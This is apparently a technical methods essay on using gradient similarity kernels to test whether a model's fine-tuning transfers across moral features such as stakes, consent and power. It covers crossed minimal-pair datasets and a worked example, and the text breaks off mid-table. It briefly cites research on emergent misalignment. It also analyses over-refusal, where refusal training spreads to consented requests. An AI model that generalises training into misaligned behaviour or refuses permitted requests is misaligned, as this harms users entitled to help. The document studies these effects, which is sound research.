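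A forecast needs the loss as the output for the training example and the margin as the output for the new situation. This is because the optimizer will follow the loss gradient, which also depends on how surprising the example is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) combines them this way, multiplying the direction of the first Adam step on a dataset by the gradient of each probe's margin toward a misaligned continuation.

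### Raw inner product or cosine

The one-step rule uses the raw inner product, which grows with the length of both gradient vectors. That length depends partly on the number of tokens in the response, which has little to do with the situation. If the tokens' gradients were unrelated to one another, summing 100 of them would give a vector about ten times as long as one token's gradient, and averaging them would give one about a tenth as long. So a summed loss favors long responses and an averaged loss favors short ones. *LESS* (2024), which selects instruction data by gradient similarity to a small target set, averages over tokens and uses the cosine to stop short responses from dominating. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) gives the same reason for normalizing.

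The cosine is k(x, x′) / √(k(x, x) k(x′, x′)). It discards the size of the gradient features, which is informative because training changes the model's output more in situations where they are large. *CompassPlay* (2026) compared the cosine with the raw inner product as rewards for a model that proposes training problems for another model. The raw inner product gave higher accuracy on unfamiliar problems early and midway through training. The cosine moved ahead at around step 160, and over the final quarter it led by 2.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem and 3.0 on unfamiliar ones. Each score was tested in only one run, so this is weak evidence about which score is better.

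*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) includes a simple control that ranks examples by the length of their gradients, without using a target behavior. If high-stakes requests had longer gradients than low-stakes ones, a raw score could separate them without any similarity in direction. When ranking by length works about as well as the full score, the score is mostly measuring length.

Cosines between individual examples can also be small because their gradients are noisy. When comparing groups A and B, Kim and colleagues correct for this by dividing the average cosine between the groups by √(c_A c_B), where c_A is the average cosine between different members of A, and c_B is the same for B. If c_A is 0.04, c_B is 0.09 and the average cosine between the groups is 0.03, the corrected value is 0.03/0.06, or 0.5. The correction assumes that each gradient is a group signal plus independent noise,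 and it becomes unstable when c_A or c_B is close to zero.

### Plain or sign-based gradients

For a run with Adam, the forecast should use the sign-based kernel described earlier, with signs on the training side only. Malladi and colleagues also define a symmetric version with signs on both sides, which makes kernel regression easier but no longer gives the size of the change in the new situation. *LESS* follows Adam more closely. It pairs the plain gradient of the target with the update Adam would make on the training example, using the running averages stored in the optimizer (*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, 2026). Those averages exist only after some training, so *LESS* requires a short warm-up run.

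Plain gradients are the better default for studying how the checkpoint groups situations. Using only the signs of the gradients gives a parameter with a derivative of 0.000001 as much weight as one with a derivative of 10, so noise from millions of barely relevant parameters could hide a small effect of consent. If the cross-topic contrast is positive with plain gradients but negative with signs, the grouping depends on how one weights the parameters. In that case, a forecast for Adam should rely on the sign-based result.

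### Which tokens to include

The loss should cover only the response. If it also covers the prompt, the gradient includes what the model would learn from predicting words like "oncology" or "overdraft", which reintroduces the topic. A margin avoids this because it treats the prompt as given.

It's less clear how much of a long response to use. The first few words often settle whether the model will refuse, and later ones tend to repeat details of the request. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier safety filter by He and colleagues that used only the first ten response tokens. The paper's own method, SimpleLoRIF, uses the full document. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues found truncation effective on math problems but thought it unlikely to work as well for longer documents. The choice mostly doesn't matter when replies are short and fixed. One can still recompute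 the score from the first token of each reply, and a large change would suggest that the remaining words add something unrelated to the decision.

### Which layers to include

Many attribution methods have used only the last layer to save computation. Yeh and colleagues argued that the last layer is the wrong choice. In a small news classifier, the average cosine between the gradients of different examples was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last, so the last-layer gradients shared a much larger common component. They also described a cancellation effect, in which different examples produce large gradients on a weight but with opposite signs, so the weight hardly changes. Such weights can dominate the similarity score while contributing little to what the model learns.

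Yeh and colleagues tested this by deleting the training examples with the highest scores and retraining. For a small BERT model that classified toxic comments, deleting examples scored with the word-embedding layer lowered the probability of the correct label by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.013 for the last layer. On a sentence-inference task, deleting 60 examples chosen with the word-embedding layer had more effect than deleting 5,000 chosen with the last layer.

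The word-embedding layer is a poor choice for separating moral features from topic. Its gradient is zero for every word that a text doesn't contain, so the inner product of two texts comes entirely from the words they share. How much a shared word contributes depends on its context. In one comparison, the similarity for "not" was 0.34 between two sentences that both used it as a negation, but −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". Even so, two medical requests share many words that a medical request and a banking request don't. Kim and colleagues left out the embedding and output tables to keep shared vocabulary from driving their results, and a test of consent should do the same.

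Reddy and colleagues instead used only the last four transformer blocks. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Yeh and colleagues compared single layers in classifiers and did not test generative tasks, while Reddy and colleagues chose the last blocks for speed. The backward pass starts at the output and can stop once it has gone through those blocks. Reddy and colleagues varied how many of the last blocks to include, so their results don't show whether earlier blocks would have done better.

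*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025), a direct reply to Yeh and colleagues, found little or no correlation between cancellation and how useful a layer was. Vitel and Chhabra added wrong labels to training sets, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, and retrained four language models. Early and middle attention layers often worked best in the larger models, and in Mistral 7B the best layers beat the worst by 10–15%. But in Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers beat removing examples at random. Scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly with each other, so adding them into a single total can hide disagreement between layers.

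This makes a breakdown by layer worthwhile, and it costs little. *Select or Project?* (2026) points out that the inner products from separate weight matrices add up. If we store them for each pair, along with each situation's inner product with itself, we can work out the cosine for any set of layers S later:

cos_S(x, x′) = Σ k_ℓ(x, x′) / √(Σ k_ℓ(x, x) · Σ k_ℓ(x′, x′))

Here k_ℓ is the kernel value from matrix ℓ, and each sum runs over the matrices in S. With 100 situations and 200 matrices, storing k_ℓ for every pair of situations takes only about a million numbers. The choice of S is more limited when forecasting a training run, because it must include all the parameters that the run will train.

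### Whether to correct for curvature

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction. They put a matrix between the two gradients, giving gᵀH⁻¹g′, where H contains the second derivatives of the training loss. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so most methods replace it with GᵀG + λI, where the rows of G are the training gradients and λ is a small constant. Multiplying by the inverse of this matrix shrinks the gradient components along directions that many training examples share.

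If the rows of G are the gradient features of the training situations, the correction leads back to a familiar formula:

gᵀ(GᵀG + λI)⁻¹Gᵀr = kₓᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹r

The right-hand side is the change after training to convergence, with λ added for stability, whereas the plain kernel describes only one step. The correction accounts for the longer training. The converged formula already includes this correction, so it shouldn't be applied again.

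In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much a curvature correction matters. On GPT2-small, they used each score to predict a ranking of outputs, then correlated it with the ranking they got by retraining on subsets of the data. The correlation was 0.058 for plain inner products and 0.312 with the correction. On OLMo-3-7B, they took one extra training step on the top-scoring examples, which raised the probability of the target response by 0.41% with plain inner products and 0.55% with the correction. The correction helped less in this second test, as the formulas would suggest for a single step, but the two tests also used different models.

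A good reason to leave the correction out here is that it makes the score depend on the training set as well as the checkpoint. In the toy model with squared lengths of 10, 4 and 1 for the common, topic and consent parts, sharing consent status adds half as much similarity as sharing a topic under the plain kernel. After a correction based on the same four requests, with λ = 1, it adds nine tenths as much, even though the checkpoint hasn't changed. Reddy and colleagues drop the correction because they only need to rank examples. That reason isn't sufficient, since the GPT2-small result is itself a rank correlation and the correction raised it more than fivefold.

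### SimpleLoRIF

Large studies can't store full gradients, so they have to compress them. SimpleLoRIF, which Reddy and colleagues adapted from LoRIF, works on one linear layer at a time.

1. At each token, the layer has a vector of inputs and a vector of output gradients. The weight gradient is the sum, over tokens, of the outer products of these two vectors. SimpleLoRIF multiplies each vector by a fixed random matrix that reduces it to 32 numbers, then sums the outer products of the short vectors. The result is a 32-by-32 matrix M, and the full gradient never has to exist. Random projection preserves inner products on average.
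2. It approximates M by a single outer product uvᵀ, keeping only its strongest component. This takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.
3. It scores two texts by adding (u · u′)(v · v′) over the layers. This bilinear score is exactly the inner product of the two approximated matrices.

Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves uvᵀ and the bilinear score unchanged. Joining u and v into one long vector and taking an ordinary inner product would be a mistake, because the same flip would reverse the sign of that inner product.

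Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 training examples with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model in 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100 GPUs. They used the scores to filter instruction data and study emergent misalignment.

However, they chose the settings on a math benchmark, by testing whether similarity to the training problems predicted which new problems a model would learn to solve. Using four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and cut the time by about 92%. Two blocks gave 0.65, and six or eight were little better than four. The size of the projection hardly mattered, whereas Li and colleagues found that larger projections clearly improved attribution. These results don't show that the last four blocks, or a rank-one approximation, preserve a difference in consent. If consent affects only a weaker component of M, the rank-one approximation deletes it.

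A study of only a few hundred situations can store more numbers per gradient. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* adds every entry of the gradient, with a random sign, to one of 65,536 buckets. The error in a cosine is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of buckets, so it would be about 0.09 with 128 buckets but only 0.004 with 65,536. An earlier version of that code kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered the embeddings of about 43 tokens and missed the words under study. Comparing the compressed scores with exact inner products for a few pairs can catch such errors.

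### A default and a robustness check

| Choice | To see how the checkpoint groups situations | To forecast a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Margin on both sides | Loss for the training example, margin for the new situation |
| Scaling | Cosine | Raw inner product |
| Optimizer | Plain gradients | Sign-based on the training side for early Adam |
| Tokens | The same short replies everywhere | Short replies for the margin, all trained tokens for the loss |
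| Layers | All weight matrices except the embedding and output tables | All trained parameters |
| Curvature | No correction | None for a few steps, the converged formula for a long run |

The result should also hold when at least two other choices, selected in advance, are changed one at a time. The wording of the replies and the set of layers are good candidates, because changing either could easily overturn a result about consent. If the cross-topic contrast in cosine is 0.04 by default, 0.03 with a new pair of replies, and 0.05 in the middle third of the layers, the conclusion holds. If the contrast were −0.02 in the middle layers, the finding would be that the grouping depends on the layer.

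*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The gradient methods included raw, normalized, Adam-adjusted and curvature-adjusted versions. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed only moderately on how to rank the training examples, and gradient methods agreed little with those based on internal activations or shared words. Agreement between several versions of the gradient score would therefore be informative, but it can't rule out a flaw in the situations, since every version uses the same ones.

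## Write situations that separate moral features from topic and style

If a moral feature always comes with the same topic in a set of situations, no choice of output, scaling or layers can separate the two. Moral features and topics often occur together in ordinary data. For example, people mention high stakes mostly when they write about medicine, weapons or large sums of money, and they tend to use alarming words when they do.

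Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes requests, all about medicine or banking. Medicine accounts for 90% of the high-stakes requests and 10% of the low-stakes ones. Two random requests with the same stakes share a topic 82% of the time, compared with 18% for two requests with different stakes. If sharing a topic adds 4 to the kernel value, as in the toy model, the kernel value will be 2.56 higher on average for pairs with the same stakes, even if stakes have no effect on the gradients. If medicine made up half of each group, the difference due to topic would disappear.

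Generated data has the same problem. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activations. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on particular words. They then generated the situations first and the messages second, and used a classifier based only on which words occur to find and remove examples dominated by words like "minor" or "trivial". The finished probe still rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit" doors as high-stakes, but rated it as low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency".

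### Build the crossed set

A crossed set removes these correlations by design, because each moral feature appears equally often with each topic and style. It takes six steps.

1. Choose the topics and styles, then write situations for every combination. Each topic has to allow both versions of the moral feature. Consent can be present or absent in medicine and in banking, but it's hard to write a low-stakes request about nerve gas.
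2. Write minimal pairs, meaning two versions of one situation that differ by a few words and in one moral feature. Emergent misalignment researchers did something similar when they compared insecure code with the same code requested for teaching.
3. Match the length and position of the edit, counting in the tested model's own tokens. An extra "not" in one version shifts every later token.
4. Remove cue words such as "consent" and "dangerous", and change the edited words from topic to topic. If every version without consent contains "refused", two of them may be similar only because of that word. Ideally, the same word marks consent in one topic and its absence in another.
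5. Add control pairs of the same form. Some should change an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week. Others should change something that matters but isn't moral, such as whether a website accepts or rejects a file. If a rejected file is as similar to a forbidden disclosure as another forbidden disclosure is, the kernel is grouping obstacles in general.
6. Ask people who don't know the labels or the hypothesis to rate every pair on all three moral features. This catches pairs that were meant to change only the stakes but also changed consent.

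Before computing gradients, one can train a simple classifier on word counts and length, using all topics but one, and test it on the remaining topic. If it predicts the moral label better than chance, some surface cues remain. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) makes a similar argument about probes that predict whether a model will follow the system's instruction or the user's when the two conflict. A model that sometimes follows each must represent the difference somehow, so a probe that beats chance is expected. The paper therefore compares its probe with a baseline that uses only surface features. The probe's peak score of 0.97 was 17 points above that baseline, a much smaller gain than over chance.

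### Sets for stakes, consent and power

The sets below cross two topics with two styles, which gives eight situations per moral feature. A real study would need many more topics, but these are enough to show the method. In every situation the assistant is asked to do something, so the same short replies for declining and acting fit all of them.

For stakes, each request asks the assistant to act before anyone has checked a detail.

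| Topic and style | Situation | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, formal | Please approve this injection before anyone checks the dose. The syringe holds ___ . | insulin | saline |
| Medical, casual | hey, can you bin this antivenom before anyone checks the label? we have ___ more vials | zero | ninety |
| Banking, formal | Please send this payment before anyone checks the account number. The amount is one ___ dollars. | million | hundred |
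| Banking, casual | hey, can you close this account before anyone checks the name? her ___ gets paid into it | pension | cashback |

The larger number raises the stakes for the payment but lowers them for the antivenom, so a kernel that tracked the size of numbers would not produce a consistent contrast. None of the edits introduces an alarming word. The model can distinguish the stakes of insulin from those of saline only if it has learned what a wrong dose of each can do.

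For consent, a colleague reports what the affected person said.

| Topic and style | Situation | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, formal | Mr. Reyes has requested his sister's test results. She ___ their release to him. Please send them. | permits | forbids |
| Medical, casual | hey, reyes wants his sister's test results. she told us ___ this morning. can you send them? | yes | no |
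| Banking, formal | Mrs. Okafor has requested her husband's account statement. He has ___ her access to it. Please send it. | renewed | revoked |
| Banking, casual | hey, okafor wants her husband's statement. he told us he has ___ problem with that. can you send it? | no | a |

Here "no" marks refusal in one casual message and agreement in the other. Keeping the colleague as the speaker in every version also matters, because if the formal versions quoted a file and the casual ones came from the person who wants the record, the evidence for consent would be weaker in the casual style.

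For power, one person wants to borrow another's car, and the edit reverses who controls whom.

| Topic and style | Situation | Borrower has power | Owner has power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, formal | Ana wishes to borrow Ben's car. ___ at the clinic. Please write to Ben for her. | Ana supervises Ben | Ben supervises Ana |
| Medical, casual | hey, can you ask cal to lend dee his car? ___ | cal's clinic shifts depend on dee | dee's clinic shifts depend on cal |
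| Banking, formal | Eva wishes to borrow Finn's car. ___ at the bank. Please write to Finn for her. | Eva decides on Finn's loan | Finn decides on Eva's loan |
| Banking, casual | hey, can you ask gus to lend hal his car? ___ | gus needs hal to approve his mortgage | hal needs gus to approve his mortgage |

Both versions contain the same words, so word counts can't separate them. Word order alone can't either, because the powerful person comes first in the formal edits and second in the casual ones. These pairs test the direction of power, but not whether there is a power difference at all. A third version, in which the two people are equals, would test that.

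*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) varies power by giving models roles, such as school principal and teacher or justice and lawyer. Such role pairs are a good source of further situations, but the justice and lawyer pair also introduces a courtroom setting, so each setting needs to include both directions of power.

### A template: moral pairs and the word "morally"

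*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) offers the best template so far. It begins with prompts like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". A part of the model that changes this answer could be responding to moral content, to the judgment of conduct by any standard, or only to the word "morally", and prompts of this kind alone can't separate the three.

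Liga and colleagues wrote three kinds of minimal pairs. Moral pairs differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. Other normative pairs differ in prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, such as inspecting versus forgetting the tent before a camping trip. Descriptive pairs differ in how good a thing is, without judging anyone's conduct. The two versions of a pair differ in one to three tokens and have equal length in every model's tokenizer. Moral and other normative pairs share four sentence templates.

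Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories or the expected results. For each pair, they chose the better version and rated from 0 to 3 how much each standard accounted for the difference. A pair stayed in the set if at least four annotators agreed with its intended better version and its intended class. Moral pairs also needed a median moral rating of at least 2, and the other pairs needed a median of at most 1. This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. The mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative ones.

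Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and planned analyses before running any model on these pairs. They then gave each phrase, with and without "morally" at the end, to 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran the model on the worse version but replaced the output of one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens, with its output from the better version. They divided the size of the resulting change in the answer by the total for all heads to get that head's share of the effect. An earlier search on separate moral pairs had identified ten heads in each model that seemed to handle moral content.

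Those ten heads were used for every kind of norm. With "morally" in the prompt, their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on other normative pairs (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 times (interval 0.84 to 0.96). Removing the heads weakened the preference for the better version by about a fifth to a quarter for both moral and other normative pairs.

The heads carried about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive ones. Liga and colleagues then added 58 descriptive pairs about people, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share of the effect on these pairs as on normative ones. So the heads seem to respond to what is good or bad for a person, even if nobody has done anything right or wrong.

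The cue word mattered far more for features from sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In one dictionary, 91 features had seemed to separate moral prompts from neutral ones, with a mean activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral prompts. Ending the neutral prompts in "morally" instead raised the mean on those prompts to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts in "typically" lowered the mean on those to 0.007. On the new pairs, with "morally" in the prompt, the features found this way in all 14 dictionaries were at least 70% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. The dictionaries captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so these results mainly show that a cue word can easily mislead a search for moral features.

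The study did not compute gradients, and it pooled consent with other moral standards, so it doesn't show how the kernel treats consent. But if a model uses the same components to judge a theft and a rude remark, training on one may well change how it judges the other. Without pairs about etiquette or prudence, a researcher could mistake a response to anything bad for a response to consent.

Two of the study's other checks also apply to kernels. Nearly every head had a larger raw effect on moral pairs than on the first set of control pairs, which had different endings and answers. In a pilot with one model, the average effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on those controls, but only 1.03 times the effect on normative pairs with the same ending and answers. A kernel comparison should likewise keep everything outside the edit identical. The heads chosen on one set of moral pairs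 also tended to look special on that set, so anyone who picks a layer for its large consent contrast should test it on new situations.

Liga and colleagues also wrote pairs they call twins, in which only the person who bears the consequence changes. One twin contrasts driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral member in 90% of 23 twins. Twins would be a useful control in a study of stakes because the size of the harm stays the same, so a kernel that tracked only stakes would not distinguish the two members.

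### Do models represent moral features at all?

The kernel can separate two situations only if the model processes them differently, so a useful first check is whether the model represents the moral feature at all. Models do represent broad moral categories. When Liga and colleagues had models complete "is a matter of" after each phrase, the models favored the standard annotators had chosen, such as morality or etiquette, for 81–92% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance.

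Two other studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used short scenarios to find a direction in the activations for each of the first five foundations, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled. Even in base models, posts about a foundation scored higher along its direction than posts that broke social norms. The separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Adding the directions to the activations changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, so the directions affect behavior.

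The effect of instruction tuning on these directions varied by model. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. This is a good reason to run the test on the exact checkpoint that will be fine-tuned.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations on small OLMo models. The probes were nearly perfect from the first layer on, though each was tested on only eight pairs. Success that early suggests to me that the probes relied heavily on word choice. The six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The study did not control for emotional charge, which could explain this similarity because moral sentences are often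 emotional.

The study also shows that matching strongly affects measured similarity. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the non-moral concepts with one shared pool of neutral sentences, instead of giving each sentence its own matched neutral sentence, the shared pool raised their average cosine to 0.53, higher than that of the moral foundations.

Evidence on the three features considered here is less direct. For stakes, the attention probe from McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUC above 0.91 on outside datasets when it read a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. But those datasets didn't vary stakes independently of topic and style, and the "emergency exit" error shows that words still influenced the probe.

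In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, the closest work on consent, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) tested three aspects of privacy: the type of information, who receives it, and the terms on which it is shared, which can include the person's permission. For each aspect, they wrote 100 contexts and varied that aspect across five values while holding the other two fixed. Classifiers recognized the five values almost perfectly in all four models. Directions that separated the values of one aspect classified those of the other two with accuracy close to the 20% expected by chance. This shows that models represent the aspects separately, but a classifier could recognize a value from its wording if the same phrases recur across contexts. A consent probe needs to be accurate on topics and phrasings absent from its training data.

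The evidence is weakest for power. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) finds a graded direction for the authority of the person making a claim, with physicians clearly separated from other personas. One shared direction explains 82% of the variation in a Qwen model and 91% in a Gemma model. But the authority here is expertise, and a physician can be a trusted source on medicine without having any control over the listener.

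### Readable features can count for little in the kernel

A probe can find a feature in the activations that hardly affects the kernel. To see why, take one weight matrix and one token in each of two situations. Let a be the activations that enter the matrix, and δ the backpropagated signal, meaning the derivatives of the behavior margin with respect to the matrix's outputs. As in the first step of SimpleLoRIF, the weight gradient is the outer product of a and δ, so the matrix contributes

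(a · a′)(δ · δ′)

to the kernel. With more tokens, the contribution is the sum of this product over all pairs of tokens, one from each situation. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, give the general form for a network that doesn't reuse its weights. The kernel is a weighted sum of products of activations, and the weights depend on how strongly the neurons that receive each activation affect the output in both situations.

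Now suppose the activations have a common part with squared length 90, a topic part with squared length 9, and a consent part with squared length 1 that reverses when consent is absent. For two situations from different topics, a · a′ is 91 if they share consent status and 89 if they don't. A probe could perfectly separate situations with consent from those without it, because it can give the other parts zero weight. The kernel includes all three parts, so consent changes this factor by only about 2%.

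The backpropagated signal can reduce the effect further or increase it. The last layer's MLP module handles each token separately, so its outputs at earlier prompt tokens can't affect the reply, and δ is zero there. A probe might read consent perfectly from those tokens, but they add nothing to that module's part of the kernel. But if δ · δ′ is 1 when consent status matches and 0.5 when it doesn't, the full products are 91 and 44.5, so consent makes a large difference. Probing activations therefore can't show how much a feature contributes to the kernel. Comparing the cross-topic contrast in a · a′ with the contrast in the full kernel, layer by layer, shows whether that contribution comes from the activations or the backpropagated signal.

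Topic may dominate the activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) distinguishes a feature's role in producing the output from how much of the variation in the activations it explains. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to output one easy feature and one hard feature. Both had the same role in the final layer, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation and the hard one about 5%, so similarity measures mostly reflected the easy feature. Consent is probably harder to compute than topic because it depends on who agreed to what.

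Charpiat and colleagues prove a limited guarantee in the other direction. If two inputs have identical gradients in a network that doesn't reuse weights, they also have identical activations wherever a change would affect the output. A feature the model uses therefore can't disappear completely from the gradients. But transformers reuse weights at every token, which weakens the guarantee, and gradients that differ can still have a cosine similarity of 0.999.

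A model can also represent a feature without using it much in its behavior. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B leaked private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios, even though a probe on its activations could tell appropriate from inappropriate sharing. In eight smaller models, Liga and colleagues removed or replaced the direction associated with moral words. This weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair in seven of the models, but only by 2–11%. These experiments measured answers, not gradients, but they make it unsafe to assume that a feature has a large effect on the kernel because a probe detects it well.

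### When people disagree about the labels

Even careful raters will disagree about some situations, and they seem especially likely to disagree about power. In *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), two native speakers labeled each scene from a set of French and Egyptian Arabic films. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.98 and 1.00 for characters' gender, but only 0.57 and 0.44 for the difference in power between characters. In a film about an abusive father, one annotator saw paternal authority where the other saw coercion. More training might not remove this disagreement, because it is about which kinds of control are legitimate.

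Using a language model as the only annotator could hide such disputes. Where model labels differed from people's in this study, the models had most often labeled coercion and control through rewards as legitimate authority. A set of situations about power labeled that way could lose the cases that matter most. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label stakes and checked some of its labels against people's. They call high stakes a fuzzy and subjective concept, and discarded examples with middling scores or low confidence. That's reasonable for training a probe, but it means their results mostly describe clear cases.

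People also disagree about which features are morally relevant. Some psychologists reduce moral judgment to perceived harm. On that view, releasing test results against the sister's wishes is wrong only if it hurts her, so consent isn't a separate moral feature. Moral Foundations Theory allows several independent concerns, but its authority foundation treats undermining authority as a wrong. Someone worried about coercion sees the same authority as a reason for caution. No kernel measurement can settle these disputes, so it's better to report separate results for stakes, consent and power than a single "moral similarity" score. Readers who reject one feature can then still use the results for the others.

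When raters disagree about a situation, researchers should keep every rating and decide which pairs will count in the main result before computing the kernel. Suppose four of five raters agree on 42 power pairs and split on another 18. The main result could use the 42, with a second analysis of all 60 and a third of the disputed 18 alone. Liga and colleagues repeated their analysis with all the rated pairs and with stricter subsets, and the ratio between moral and normative pairs stayed close to 1.

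If the disagreement follows a pattern, averaging the labels would hide it. For example, two raters might always count a parent's control as legitimate while the other three don't. One can then compute the cross-topic contrast separately with each group's labels. A larger contrast with one group's labels means that the checkpoint's grouping fits that group's view better, but it is no evidence that the view is correct.

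## Read the similarity matrix

Kernel values between all the situations in a crossed set form a square table, the similarity matrix, with one row and one column per situation. A set of 100 situations has 4,950 different pairs, so the matrix needs summarizing. Knowing which feature explains most of the similarity is a poor guide to transfer, though it is the obvious summary. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

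### A matrix dominated by topic

The situations are medical or banking, with consent absent or given, which makes four cells. Averaging over pairs of different situations gives four numbers.

| Pair of situations | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same topic, same consent status | 0.62 |
| Same topic, different consent status | 0.54 |
| Different topic, same consent status | 0.16 |
| Different topic, different consent status | 0.10 |

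To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every gradient feature has length 1, so the cosine equals the inner product, and that the refusal margin starts at 0 everywhere.

Changing only the topic lowers the similarity by 0.46, while changing only the consent status lowers it by 0.08. The eigenvalues of the four-by-four table of cell averages also show that topic affects similarity more than consent status does. An eigenvector is a set of scores, one per cell, that multiplying by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

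| Pattern | Medical, no consent | Medical, consent | Banking, no consent | Banking, consent | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | + | + | + | + | 1.42 |
| Topic | + | + | − | − | 0.90 |
| Consent | + | − | + | − | 0.14 |
| Consent, reversed between topics | + | − | − | + | 0.02 |

Apart from the common pattern, topic accounts for 85% of the total. Even so, what the model learns about consent in medicine may carry over to other topics, depending on the training data.

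### Training on one cell

Suppose the hospital trains only on medical cases without consent, each with a target of +1. With many examples, the converged formula divides each cell's similarity to the training cell by 0.62. The predicted change is 0.54/0.62 = 0.87 on medical cases with consent, 0.16/0.62 = 0.26 on banking cases without it, and 0.10/0.62 = 0.16 on banking cases with it. The increase in refusal therefore depends more on topic than on consent. The sister with a signed release faces almost the full increase, while the caller asking for someone else's bank records faces about a quarter of it. More training won't help, because these are the values at convergence.

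Refusal training is often one-sided in this way. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to models learning to refuse in response to the harmless cues in harmful training prompts as well as the harmful ones. Refusal-only data doesn't show the model which cues to ignore.

### Training on both medical cells

Now suppose the hospital adds medical cases with consent, with a target of −1. The two training cells have a similarity of 0.54 to each other, and the formula gives them weights of equal size and opposite sign, ±1/(0.62 − 0.54), or ±12.5. The prediction for banking cases without consent is then

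12.5 × 0.16 − 12.5 × 0.10 = 0.75

and for banking cases with consent it is −0.75. As with the matched pair considered earlier, the part that all medical cases share cancels out. The model has never trained on a banking case, yet the formula predicts three quarters of the full effect there, in the right direction for both kinds of request. This happens with the same similarity matrix that gave such a poor result for one-sided training.

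The 0.75 is the ratio of two differences. The cross-topic contrast is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06, and the within-topic contrast, which is the same difference for two situations from one topic, is 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08. I'll call 0.06/0.08 the transfer ratio. For each topic, subtracting the average gradient features of cases with consent from those of cases without consent gives a difference vector. The transfer ratio is the cosine between the medical and banking difference vectors when they are equally long, as they are here. It measures how closely the direction in which a lack of consent shifts the gradients matches between the two topics, however far apart the topics are.

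This transfer takes time, though. The table for the two medical cells has an eigenvalue of 0.62 + 0.54 = 1.16 for the direction they share and 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08 for the contrast between them. The remaining error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt) (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*), so learning the contrast takes 14.5 times as long as learning the shared direction.

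Stopping training early could make the run look like a failure. Suppose the model starts out releasing every medical record, with a margin of −1 in both medical cells. When training has removed 90% of the error along the shared direction, it has removed only 15% along the contrast. The margin on medical cases with consent started at its target but has now risen by 0.75, and it falls back only as training removes more of the error along the contrast. A hospital that stopped at this point would see over-refusal and might blame the data.

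The contrast also needs more examples. Each situation has a similarity of 1 with itself but only 0.62 with others in its cell, so training on a few examples partly fits their peculiarities. With n examples in each medical cell, the prediction for banking cases without consent is 0.06n/(0.38 + 0.08n), which is 0.13 for one example per cell, 0.51 for ten and 0.72 for a hundred.

### Without a cross-topic contrast

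If we lower one number so that two cases from different topics have a similarity of 0.10 whether or not they share consent status, the topic eigenvalue rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Topic therefore explains about as much as before, but the cross-topic contrast and the transfer are now both zero.

| New situation | Train on medical cases without consent | Train on both medical cells | Train on both, with 0.16 lowered to 0.10 |
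|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no consent | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
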